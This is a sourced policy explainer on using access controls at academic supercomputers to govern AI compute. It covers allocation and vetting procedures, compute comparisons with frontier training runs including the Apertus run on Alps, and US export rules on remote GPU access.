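# Access controls on academic supercomputers as a tool of AI compute governance

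## What is an academic supercomputer, and what would controlling access to it mean?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development by controlling or monitoring the computing hardware it needs. Most writing on it concerns chip makers, cloud companies and the few firms that train the largest models. But academic supercomputers often contain the same kinds of chip that those firms use. An academic supercomputer is a large shared machine that a university or public research centre runs mainly for research. Thousands of researchers use these machines, some of them logging in from abroad. An access control is any rule or technical check on who may use the machine, how much of it, and for what purpose. The policy question is whether such controls can slow capability diffusion, the spread of an AI capability from the first developers who have it to everyone else.

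### Why anyone would govern hardware

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argued that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Large installations are detectable because they use so much electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once, whereas a published algorithm can be freely copied and cannot be taken back. Chips are also quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Finally, few firms make them. TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia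 had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The paper rated compute high on all four properties, but rated data and algorithms low on detectability and talent low on quantifiability.

Measuring compute takes two units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and total FLOP measures how much calculation went into training a model. Machine speed is FLOP per second. The two connect like this:

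training compute (FLOP) = peak speed (FLOP per second) × running time (seconds) × utilisation

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which argues for a worldwide means of pausing AI training, cites 10^20 FLOP per second as a figure that regulatory proposals use for clusters and 10^25 FLOP as one they use for training runs. The second is a training compute threshold, an amount above which a legal duty or ban applies. How quickly a cluster reaches that threshold depends on its utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the software achieves. At the 30% utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assumed in a cost estimate, a cluster of 10^20 FLOP per second would reach 10^25 FLOP in just under four days. Analysts often restate the size of such a cluster in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.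 At roughly 990 trillion low-precision operations per second per chip, this cluster equals about 100,000 H100s. Supercomputer rankings use a different test at higher precision, so the petaflop figures that universities quote do not convert directly.

The four properties apply unevenly to a university machine. A concentrated supply chain can help a government stop chips from reaching a buyer, but it doesn't help control chips that a university has already installed. Universities advertise their supercomputers, so the machines are easy to detect. However, Sastry and colleagues point out that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it, and that the owner would have to monitor the work and tell AI jobs from everything else. Excludability and quantifiability carry over better, because the operator can refuse a login and meter what each project uses.

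In the same paper, Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI compute and non-AI compute from governance, which is a reason to leave many of these machines alone. They write that no "university lab" will be operating at 10^26 operations, the scale of a training run they priced at $100 million or more. They had in mind a lab buying time from a cloud company, not a national centre with its own hardware.

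### Three kinds of machine

What separates academic machines from one another, for access purposes, is who hands out the time.

The university controls access to a campus cluster. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts university-owned high-performance computing (HPC) clusters at roughly 0.1 to 10 petaflops, with a few above that range (a petaflop is 10^15 FLOP per second). On some campuses, professors own some of the nodes, the individual computers that make up the cluster, in what is called a "condominium" arrangement. Users come from a broad range of fields. At Washington University in St. Louis, 979 of 1,298 sponsors belonged to the medical school and 104 to engineering, according to *Institutionalizing Best Practices in Research Computing* (2026).

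A national system serves researchers across a country, and a funding body or a programme acting for it awards the time. In the United States, the main route is ACCESS, a programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF). The Dutch national system is Snellius. *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (2026) describes how the research council NWO evaluates large requests for time on Snellius, while SURF, which operates the machine, handles small requests directly. Institutions can also get access by contract or by investing in the hardware, without an academic review of each project. A machine's size and location don't reliably show whether it is a national system. Purdue University runs Gautschi, at about 10 petaflops, for its own campus, and the smaller Anvil, at 5.3 petaflops, for the whole country through ACCESS.

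Government laboratories own the largest machines that academics can use. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has reached 1.35 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops) and is open to researchers from universities, industry and government. The Department of Energy's INCITE programme gave 75 projects 60% of the available time for 2026 on the leadership machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2026). Shu and colleagues put these laboratories and the NSF centres in a single class, but separating them makes more sense for a study of access because different agencies decide who can use them.

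### From application to running job

Suppose a chemist at an American university wants to train a model that predicts how molecules bind. She works with a doctoral student and a colleague in Munich. Her campus cluster is too busy, so she applies to ACCESS for an allocation, a metered grant of machine time to a research project. As principal investigator (PI), she would hold the allocation and be responsible for everyone added to it.

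Under its *Allocations Policies*, ACCESS requires a principal investigator (PI) to be a US-based researcher or educator, at graduate-student level or above, at a university, non-profit, federally funded research centre, military academy or company. The PI's email domain must match their employer's, a condition that ACCESS announced in its *Important update* of September 2025. This condition excludes retired and self-employed scientists. On paper, ACCESS also excludes PIs who merely front for a researcher abroad, because it requires the PI to play a substantive part in the project.

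ACCESS's *Project Types* describes four tiers of allocation, with longer proposals required for larger requests. Explore provides up to 400,000 credits for a short overview, Discover up to 1.5 million for a one-page proposal, and Accelerate up to 3 million for a proposal of at most three pages. Maximize has no fixed ceiling, allows proposals of up to ten pages and opens twice a year. For Explore and Discover, ACCESS checks only that the applicant is eligible and the machine is suitable. A panel judges Accelerate and Maximize proposals on their method, research plan, efficient use of the machine and fit with any supporting grant. ACCESS does not review the science again if a funder has already done so. None of the criteria concerns what a finished model might be able to do.

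The panel can cut or reject a request, but ACCESS (2024) reported that the 90 projects given awards in the Maximize round that closed in September 2024 received, on average, 90% of what they had requested. Their awards totaled more than 4 million GPU hours. Split evenly, that is about 44,000 hours per project, or five GPUs running for a year.

The chemist must exchange her credits for hours on a particular machine, and the centre that runs it can approve, change or decline the exchange. She gets at most half of the credits for her grade at the start and has to file a progress report to get the rest.

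Next the chemist adds users to her project. ACCESS allows collaborators outside the United States as long as they have no association with a restricted entity, which is an organisation on a government list that bars or limits dealings with it. The relevant lists are the Commerce Department's Entity List, two Defense Department lists and one from a 2021 executive order. ACCESS also bars anyone associated with a state sponsor of terrorism. The chemist is the first person responsible for checking, because *ACCESS Acceptable Use Policy* (Withers, 2023) requires PIs to vet their users and attest that each username belongs to the intended person. Since February 2026 the NSF has wanted ACCESS to verify foreign users as well. Although her student works down the corridor, if he is a foreign national, US law can treat the release of controlled technology or source code to him as an export to his own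 country (a "deemed export").

Everyone then needs an account and a way to sign in. ACCESS's *Creating Your Account* offers a choice between an ACCESS password, with a second check through the security service Duo, and federated login, which uses credentials that a person's home institution issues and vouches for. OSG's *Registering for a new Open Science Pool Account* describes a simple federated login, in which the user picks a university from a list, signs in there, and never has a separate password. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian cluster built with standard chips and networking, where most of the engineering effort went into the layer that handles identity, requests and per-project metering.

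A centre can still refuse a user whom ACCESS has approved. Members of ACCESS's executive council agreed, according to their minutes of 24 February 2026, that centres should do their own vetting and should not treat a user's arrival from ACCESS as clearance. The Texas Advanced Computing Center has its own version of the affiliation rule, which since 6 January 2026 has required every user to have an approved institution and a matching email address. Science gateways, which are websites that submit jobs for many people through one shared account, are an exception because the centre may not see who the individual users are.

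The chemist normally signs in to a small front-end computer, where she can prepare her work but not run anything large. To run something large, she submits a job, a script that names the program, the number of nodes and the maximum running time. The scheduler, the software that queues everybody's jobs, starts hers when enough nodes are free and deducts the hours from her project's balance. It can reject a job that exceeds that balance or the centre's limits on size and duration. None of this requires information about what the program is for.

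| Point of refusal | Who can refuse | What the check concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Applying as PI | ACCESS | Identity |
| Review of the request | ACCESS staff, or a panel for larger requests | Purpose and quantity |
| Exchange of credits for hours | The centre that runs the machine | Purpose and quantity |
| Adding a collaborator | The PI, then ACCESS | Identity |
| Account and login | The home institution and the centre | Identity |
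| Submitting a job | The scheduler | Quantity |
| While the project runs | The PI, ACCESS or the centre, by suspending a user | Purpose and conduct |

The three kinds of control rely on trust to different degrees. Controls on quantity use software that measures usage continuously. Controls on identity depend on people and institutions vouching for one another, in a chain that ends with the PI. Controls on purpose rely largely on promises. The chemist describes her work in a few pages, promises to use the machine only for that work, and later reports on how it went.

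### Two aims

People who want tighter access controls may want either of two things, and a check that serves one can be useless for the other.

One aim is to keep named foreign institutions off the machines. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), urged the NSF to revoke access to ACCESS for all Chinese entities, a wider group than the institutions on the restricted lists. By May, in *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing* (2026), the committee was counting it as a success that the NSF had closed ineligible accounts, made PIs certify their collaborators and promised reviews every six months. Those steps measure effort, and a better test is whether anyone working for a listed institution can still run a job through their own account, a borrowed one or a gateway. A harder test is whether the institution ends up with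 less computing than it would otherwise have had, which operators cannot determine from their own logs.

The other aim is to prevent anyone, of any nationality, from training a near-frontier model without oversight. Al Ramiah and colleagues divide the task into governance (setting the rule), enforcement (blocking or punishing violations) and verification (auditing afterwards). Their tools include know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a provider to verify its customers' identities before serving them. Controls would achieve this aim if no training run above an agreed threshold could start on an academic machine unless a responsible authority knew about it and could stop it, and if an audit would catch a run split across several projects to stay under the threshold. The threshold has to change over time because, as Sastry and colleagues explain, better algorithms keep lowering the compute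 needed for any given level of ability, while the compute needed to reach the frontier keeps rising. A regulator therefore has to decide whether "near-frontier" means a fixed level of ability or a distance from the current leaders.

If a visiting student from a listed university runs a small weather model, the controls have failed at the first aim, but the run doesn't matter for the second. A tenured professor with an American passport passes every identity check in the table, even when the job is an enormous language-model run.

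### The claims on each side

A supercomputing centre that already decides who logs in and meters every hour of use can refuse a user without the new hardware that some other proposals need. Supporters of access controls add that remote login undermines controls on chip sales. Roy (2026), in *House Panel Tells Group to End Chinese Access to Supercomputers*, reported Moolenaar's charge that ACCESS lets Chinese entities get round export controls by using chips such as the H100 remotely. Nextgov's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing* (2026) reported the complaint that they can do this from inside China without obtaining a licence. Compute has also affected how AI capabilities spread. Sastry and colleagues cite evidence that the first groups to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were relatively rich in compute or had large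 grants from those who were. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of BigScience, a research collaboration that used publicly granted supercomputers to make open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The case for access controls holds only if academic supercomputers are big enough to matter and refused users have nowhere comparable to go.

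Both conditions can be disputed. Shu and colleagues estimate that university systems grow by about 18% a year, compared with 78% for industry, so controls on university systems cover a shrinking share of compute, and someone denied access may rent time elsewhere. Some models also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures better than any human can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, and Sastry and colleagues warn that compute controls would either miss harmful models of that size or burden harmless work in trying to catch them. Account checks also cannot recall an open-weight model after its release, because people can download it without logging in. Garrido-Merchán describes the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC as publicly funded capacity meant for broad access, but every check also burdens users it isn't aimed at, such as the chemist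 and her colleague in Munich. One comment in ACCESS's February minutes raised the possibility of shutting down science gateways that cannot identify exactly who is using them.

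## Could a frontier AI model be trained on one?

A frontier model could not have been trained on an academic supercomputer in 2025 on a practical schedule. As of that September, the largest training compute estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, was about 5×10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. El Capitan, the largest public machine known that spring, would have needed about 11 months of uninterrupted work to do that much computation, and a campus cluster with 400 good chips would have needed a century. Both figures are best cases that assume every chip is working on the one model. Even so, a Swiss group used a public machine to train a large language model that it released in 2025, and the US government has since announced a machine several times the size of El Capitan.

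### Who owns the computing power

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues built a dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. To be included, a system had to be on one campus, use chips suited to AI, and reach at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The team ran automated Google searches over successive 12-day windows and used a language model to extract system names and chip counts from the results. They added machines from existing lists, then checked each candidate by hand.

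By their count, companies owned about 40% of total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the small remainder was in mixed ownership. The performance of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold. In March 2025, El Capitan had 22% of the performance of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 Nvidia chips. The hardware for Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, compared with about $600 million for El Capitan. El Capitan also isn't really an academic machine, since Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory runs it mainly for nuclear weapons work.

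The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, but the shift it shows from public to private ownership is probably real. Pilz and colleagues argue that the shift is too large and too consistent to be an artefact of missing systems. Governments also publish more about their machines than companies do, so the dataset probably overstates the public share. The 1% rule has the opposite effect because it excludes smaller campus clusters, whatever their combined capacity. In March 2025 the threshold was about 2,000 H100s, so a new 400-chip cluster would not have qualified.

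More recent figures count chips by owner instead of counting clusters. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This isn't directly comparable to the 80%, because the method differs and the five companies are only part of the private sector. But it implies that universities and governments together held less than 29%, since the remainder also includes xAI and every other company that owns chips.

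Controls on public machines could reach only a modest part of the world's AI compute. That doesn't rule out training a frontier model on one of them, because a training run needs one big machine rather than a large share of the total.

### From a chip count to a training run

The Top500, the standard world ranking of supercomputers, ranks machines by how fast they solve linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, which is precise to about 16 significant digits. AI training can use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, and chip designers have made arithmetic at these lower precisions far faster. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. Eagle is about 1.3 times as fast as Fugaku on the ranking test, but nearly seven times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic.

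The same thing happens with machines that do have AI chips. Frontier, the Oak Ridge machine, is rated at 1.35 exaflops and Alps, the Swiss national system, at 434 petaflops, which makes Frontier look about three times as fast. In 16-bit arithmetic, Frontier equals about 14,600 H100s and Alps about 10,750, so Frontier is only about a third faster.

It is safer to start from the chips. A machine's peak speed is the number of chips times the peak of each, and the rest of the earlier formula stays the same. For one H100 running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), at the 40% utilisation that Pilz and colleagues assume for large training runs, it gives

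9.9×10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8×10^6 ≈ 3.1×10^21 FLOP

and everything else is multiplication.

| Machine | Size in H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Share of Grok 4 estimate | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus cluster | 400 | 1.2×10^24 | 0.25% | 100 years |
| Isambard-AI (Bristol) | about 5,400 | 1.7×10^25 | 3% | 7.4 years |
| Alps (Lugano) | 10,752 | 3.3×10^25 | 7% | 3.7 years |
| JUPITER (Jülich) | about 24,000 | 7.4×10^25 | 15% | 20 months |
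| El Capitan (Livermore) | about 44,000 | 1.4×10^26 | 27% | 11 months |
| Colossus (Memphis) | 200,000 | 6.2×10^26 | 123% | 73 days |

The three European machines use Nvidia's GH200, which joins a processor to a GPU of the H100's generation, and the table treats each GH200 as one H100. The counts for Isambard-AI and JUPITER are rounded, but an error of a few hundred chips would barely change the result. El Capitan uses AMD chips, and its entry is 22% of the Colossus figure. For the campus cluster, 400 modern chips is a plausible size at a well-equipped university, but some universities are buying more. Shu and colleagues describe Texas A&M's $45 million purchase of 760 chips of the H100's generation, which would roughly double the figure in the first row.

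The Grok 4 figure is an outsider's estimate and is already old. There seems to be no public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. Pilz and colleagues cite research that estimates the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.2-fold a year. If that rate held after Grok 4, the largest run a year later would be around 2×10^27 FLOP, and JUPITER would need nearly seven years to match it. This extrapolation could be far off, but almost any plausible figure for 2026 widens the gap.

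The table also covers only the final training run. Developers first test designs on smaller models, which takes computing power too. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company machines consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. Even a research group that got all of JUPITER for 20 months would have no capacity left for experiments.

The big European machines are still significant. On the same assumptions, JUPITER would pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the regulatory proposals in about 12 days, Alps in 27 and Isambard-AI in 54. Whether that counts as "near-frontier" depends on whether the term means a fixed amount of compute, which the larger public machines can already supply, or closeness to the leaders, whom they fall further behind every year.

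### How a Swiss group trained Apertus on Alps

These calculations show what a supercomputer could do if its owners devoted it to one model. Something close to that happened in Switzerland, and the people involved documented it in detail.

In December 2023 Switzerland's two federal technology institutes, ETH Zurich and EPFL, launched the Swiss AI Initiative, a joint research programme to build open AI models. According to the initiative, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) contributed more than 10 million GPU-hours on its Alps supercomputer, and the ETH Domain, the group of federal institutions that includes both institutes, contributed 20 million Swiss francs. EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* gave the reasons. Computing power for AI was scarce, a handful of multinationals owned most of it, and Switzerland was about to switch on a machine with 10,000 of the newest chips.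 The institutes wanted to use that head start to keep research independent and protect the country's "digital sovereignty". Alps seems to have prompted the decision to build a model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include one of the Swiss project's leaders, traces the decision to the machine's launch.

Ten million GPU-hours is a little over a tenth of what the GH200s in Alps can supply in a year. The round of large ACCESS awards described earlier divided about 4 million GPU-hours among 90 projects. No ordinary review panel awards time on the Swiss scale. The operator and the two institutes agreed on a national purpose first and then set aside the hours for it.

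Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe the result. They trained two models, one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and one with 70 billion. The training text came to 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, in more than 1,800 languages. For the larger model they used between 2,048 and 4,096 chips at a time over several months. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, and the team estimates its training compute at 6.74×10^24 FLOP. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives nearly the same answer:

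6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3×10^24 FLOP

That is about 1/74 of the Grok 4 estimate. At the same rate, matching that estimate would have taken about 445 million GPU-hours, or about 45 times the programme's founding grant.

The Apertus figures can also be used to check the 40% utilisation assumed in the table. Six million GPU-hours at full H100 speed would provide about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, so the main run achieved roughly 32% of peak. But the 6 million hours exclude failures, downtime and the slow early stages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a repeat, with everything already set up, would take 90 days on 4,096 chips once overheads are included. That is nearly 9 million GPU-hours, which lowers effective utilisation to about 21%. A capable academic team on a good public machine might therefore get about half the computation shown in the table. At that rate, all of Alps would need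 seven years to match the compute used to train Grok 4, rather than 3.7.

### What the operator had to do

Much of the lost performance came from running one enormous job on a machine built for many smaller ones. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so a fault or delay in one holds up thousands of others. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the run from the operator's side. Other users' jobs slowed it through the shared file system until the team moved the training data to faster storage. A bug in the Linux kernel kept crashing nodes, and a faulty Nvidia library made the largest jobs almost certain to fail at launch. Engineers needed the hardware companies' help to trace another slowdown to the way the network prioritised one type of message.

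Preparing the training text also disrupted other users, who temporarily lost some of their access to files because of the load on shared storage. When researchers used the centre's connection to check which websites had opted out of AI crawling, the traffic looked so much like a denial-of-service attack that outside internet providers raised alerts.

CSCS also changed its rules for the project. Staff set up a separate section of the machine for large jobs, with spare nodes in case of failures, and raised the limit on a job's running time to 48 hours. They manually moved nodes from the parts of Alps that serve other communities so that the team could meet its release deadline.

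This is fairly reassuring about the risk of unsupervised training. It is unlikely that a professor could have done all of it covertly under a climate modelling project. The operator knew what the run was for, had engineers working on it for months, and could have stopped it at any time. At 4,096 chips, the run was also using 38% of the GH200s in Alps, which other users would have noticed.

However, part of that reassurance will fade. This was the first time CSCS had supported a complete run of this kind, and many of the problems needed solving only once. The standard software now includes the network fix, newer Nvidia drivers have resolved some of the memory faults, and the centre is turning its improvised tools into regular services. A second team with a similar machine would need less help and so would draw less attention. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also published their training code,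 which saves newcomers some of the work.

The case also shows that a limit on job length doesn't by itself prevent a long training run. The team trained Apertus in a long chain of jobs, none longer than 48 hours. Each job saved the state of the model shortly before its time ran out, and the next job resumed from there. A shorter limit would have forced more restarts, but it wouldn't have stopped the team. They could not have trained the model without the grant of hours and a reliable place near the front of the queue.

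The team also released the weights of both models, so anyone can download them. This probably did little to spread AI capabilities, because people could already download stronger models. CSCS (2026) announced a successor on 24 July, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on that successor, acknowledges that fully open models still trail those whose developers release the weights but not the data or methods.

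Apertus 1.5 needed less compute than a run from scratch because the team continued training the existing models, on about 2 trillion more tokens in the case of the larger one. By the rule of thumb, that took 8.4×10^23 FLOP, about an eighth of the original run. A campus cluster with 400 H100s could do as much in two to four months, depending on whether it managed 40% of peak or the 21% of the Apertus estimate. So a university cluster that could never produce a frontier model from scratch could still change a large downloaded model substantially, which an estimate based only on training from scratch misses. However, the cluster would have to run nothing else during those months, and most academic plans of this kind would fail for that reason.

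### What an ordinary user can get

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which the typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing. If the four GPUs were H100s, they would perform 1.2×10^22 FLOP in 90 days. At the per-chip speed of the Swiss main run, training the larger Apertus model on four chips would take about 170 years.

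A single unusual allocation could matter more than thousands of ordinary ones, and access is uneven. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of users of the national systems between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. But even large awards are small by frontier standards. The average Maximize project gets the equivalent of five GPUs for a year, which could provide about 6×10^22 FLOP if all five were H100s. INCITE awards are larger, averaging 0.8% of the leadership machines' time per project for 2026. On Frontier, that share is equivalent to about 117 H100s running all year, or roughly 1.5×10^24 FLOP. This is about a fifth of the training compute for Apertus and 0.3% of that for Grok 4.

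Queues are a further obstacle for anyone who wants thousands of chips at once, because the scheduler has to wait until enough nodes are free at the same time, unless the operator reserves them, as CSCS did. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) also points out that some clusters lack the networking that the most demanding AI jobs need. Splitting a run across several modest allocations on different machines creates a similar problem, because the parts have to keep exchanging results over much slower connections.

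These numbers matter for only one of the two aims, preventing near-frontier training without oversight. Small allocations are nearly irrelevant to that aim, and the cases that matter are the few in which someone is given a large part of a large machine. If the aim is to keep a listed foreign university off American machines, it is little reassurance that the university's student got five GPUs rather than 5,000. Five GPUs for a year are enough for many research papers, and the relevant comparison is with what the university could have used at home.

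### The next public machines

Those machines are getting larger. Shu and colleagues expected Horizon, the Texas Advanced Computing Center's new system, to arrive in 2025 or 2026 with about 400 petaflops for traditional work, plus a substantial AI component. That would make a US university machine about as fast as Alps on the ranking test.

The national laboratories have gone much further by bringing in industry. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips that Argonne National Laboratory plans to build with Nvidia and Oracle. Epoch AI's figures for planned clusters imply about 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second for each Blackwell chip at 16 bits, or two and a half times an H100. If the partners build Solstice as announced, it will be equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, more than Colossus had in March 2025. In 90 days at 40% utilisation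 it could perform 7.8×10^26 FLOP, well above the Grok 4 estimate. At the 21% utilisation used in the Apertus estimate, it would perform about 4×10^26 FLOP, just below the Grok 4 estimate.

AI companies are also adding computing power, and Grok 4 will be a very old benchmark by the time Solstice is running. Epoch AI's list also had xAI planning 550,000 Blackwell-generation chips for a second Colossus in 2026. But a public machine that could match the training run of a leading model from the previous year is very different from a campus cluster that would need a century to do so, and the calculation for JUPITER won't apply to Solstice. Whether such a machine could be used for a frontier-scale run would depend mainly on the people who allocate its time. At 40% utilisation, they would have to give one project nearly two-thirds of Solstice for three months.

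## What does the law say about foreign researchers who log in remotely?

A researcher in Beijing who logs in to a supercomputer in Texas generally does not need a US export licence, and neither does the university that gives her access. US export law controls the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge, and running a job remotely gives her none of these. Since 19 November 2026, a federal rule has restricted some remote use of American chips, but only in data centres outside the United States and only above a quantity that few academic projects approach. Most restrictions a foreign researcher will encounter come from the agency or centre that runs the machine.

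### Why a login is not an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US rules on exporting commercial products that also have military uses. They apply to physical goods, software and "technology", which here means technical information. Sending one of these items abroad is an export, sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing its user or use within a foreign country is a "transfer (in-country)". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which of these need a licence.

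The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began controlling advanced AI chips in October 2022. The rule also applied to computers, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since then, American companies have typically needed a licence to sell chips above certain technical thresholds to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports. Nvidia, for example, has to apply for a licence to ship an H100 to a university in Beijing.

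If Nvidia sells the same chip to a university in Texas, the sale is domestic and needs no licence. The researcher in Beijing can then send a program and data to Texas, run the program on the chip and receive the results. In a 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing, BIS concluded that the service of providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this reasoning.

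The same reasoning applies if her employer is on the Entity List. Suppliers generally need a licence to send a listed institution items covered by the regulations, but processor time isn't an item. ACCESS therefore had to write its own rule to keep people associated with restricted entities off its machines. The complaint in Congress that Chinese institutions could use ACCESS machines without a licence fairly described the law. Representative Michael Lawler made the same point about cloud services, telling Congress that physical export controls do not apply to remote access (Associated Press, 2026).

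This freedom has always had limits. If the centre sends her controlled software or technical data, that is an export, even though providing the computing isn't. BIS also warned in May 2025 about renting out computing power to train AI models for companies headquartered in China. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS treated such training as a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, which other parts of the regulations restrict. The guidance concerned particular dangerous uses, so a weather model would not ordinarily raise the problem.

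Sanctions law is much stricter because it covers services as well as goods. The Treasury Department can prohibit Americans from providing almost anything, including computer time, to a sanctioned person or country. This is why some supercomputing centres refuse every user in Iran or Cuba but accept users in China, which is not under a comprehensive US embargo.

### What deemed-export rules add

The chemist in the earlier example would make a deemed export if she showed controlled source code to a Chinese doctoral student in her laboratory, unless he was a permanent resident. Sending the same code to her colleague in Munich would be an ordinary export to Germany.

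None of this makes the student's use of an H100 a deemed export. The rule applies only if he receives technology or source code, and running a program on an H100 doesn't teach him how to design or manufacture one. Instructions for submitting a job don't normally count as "use" technology, because for most equipment the regulations define that as information covering all of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and a cluster's user guide covers only operation.

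The risk comes from what the project stores on the machine. Suppose an aerospace company gives the chemist unpublished, export-controlled source code, and she puts it in the project's shared directory. If the student opens it, the chemist may have needed a licence to share it.

Universities rely heavily on an exclusion for fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. Technology and software that arise from this research and are intended for publication fall outside the EAR. The chemist can therefore discuss her new method with the student before the paper comes out. But the exclusion does not extend to everything used in the research, so it does not exempt the aerospace company's code. It would also stop covering her own results if she let the company veto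 their publication.

Foreign researchers may run jobs on American clusters because computing time isn't an export. Even a proprietary project that meets none of the tests for fundamental research could give a foreign user processor time without an export licence, provided that the user received nothing controlled. People sometimes cite the fundamental research exclusion as the reason for this access, but its importance is in protecting the researchers' results.

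The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export classification for the weights of advanced AI models, but BIS never enforced the classification and formally removed it in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes. A student who takes home a model he trained on a university cluster no longer has to consider that classification, although restrictions on particular users and uses remain.

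### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed part of the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule it released in mid-November. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because it is an interim final rule, it is already binding while BIS accepts public comments, until 19 January 2027.

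The rule mainly targeted commercial data centres in Asia. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent them in neighbouring countries, where demand rose as new data centres opened. The rule requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, when the supplier has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, significant computing power to certain foreign entities.

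"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure that BIS uses for chips. TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, this gives

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. VOA, the US international broadcaster, put it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relayed a figure of 750 H100s or H200s from TechCrunch. Both are right. VOA's figure implies about 36,000 TPP per chip, which fits the newer Blackwell generation.

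The restricted entities are those with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent company's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which BIS lists in Country Group D:5. VOA mentions China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists countries such as Belarus, Cambodia, Iraq, Lebanon and Nicaragua, and The Vanguard USA relayed a count of 22 countries.

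The Associated Press reported that overseas data centres serving such companies must identify their end users. BIS enforces this mainly through chip exporters, who must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether restricted-country persons own or control any of its customers. WilmerHale and Holland & Knight both explain that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. A data centre that doesn't know its users may therefore be unable to buy chips.

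The duty also extends past the first customer, because the phrase "to or for" an entity covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or helps train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to ask about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to answers.

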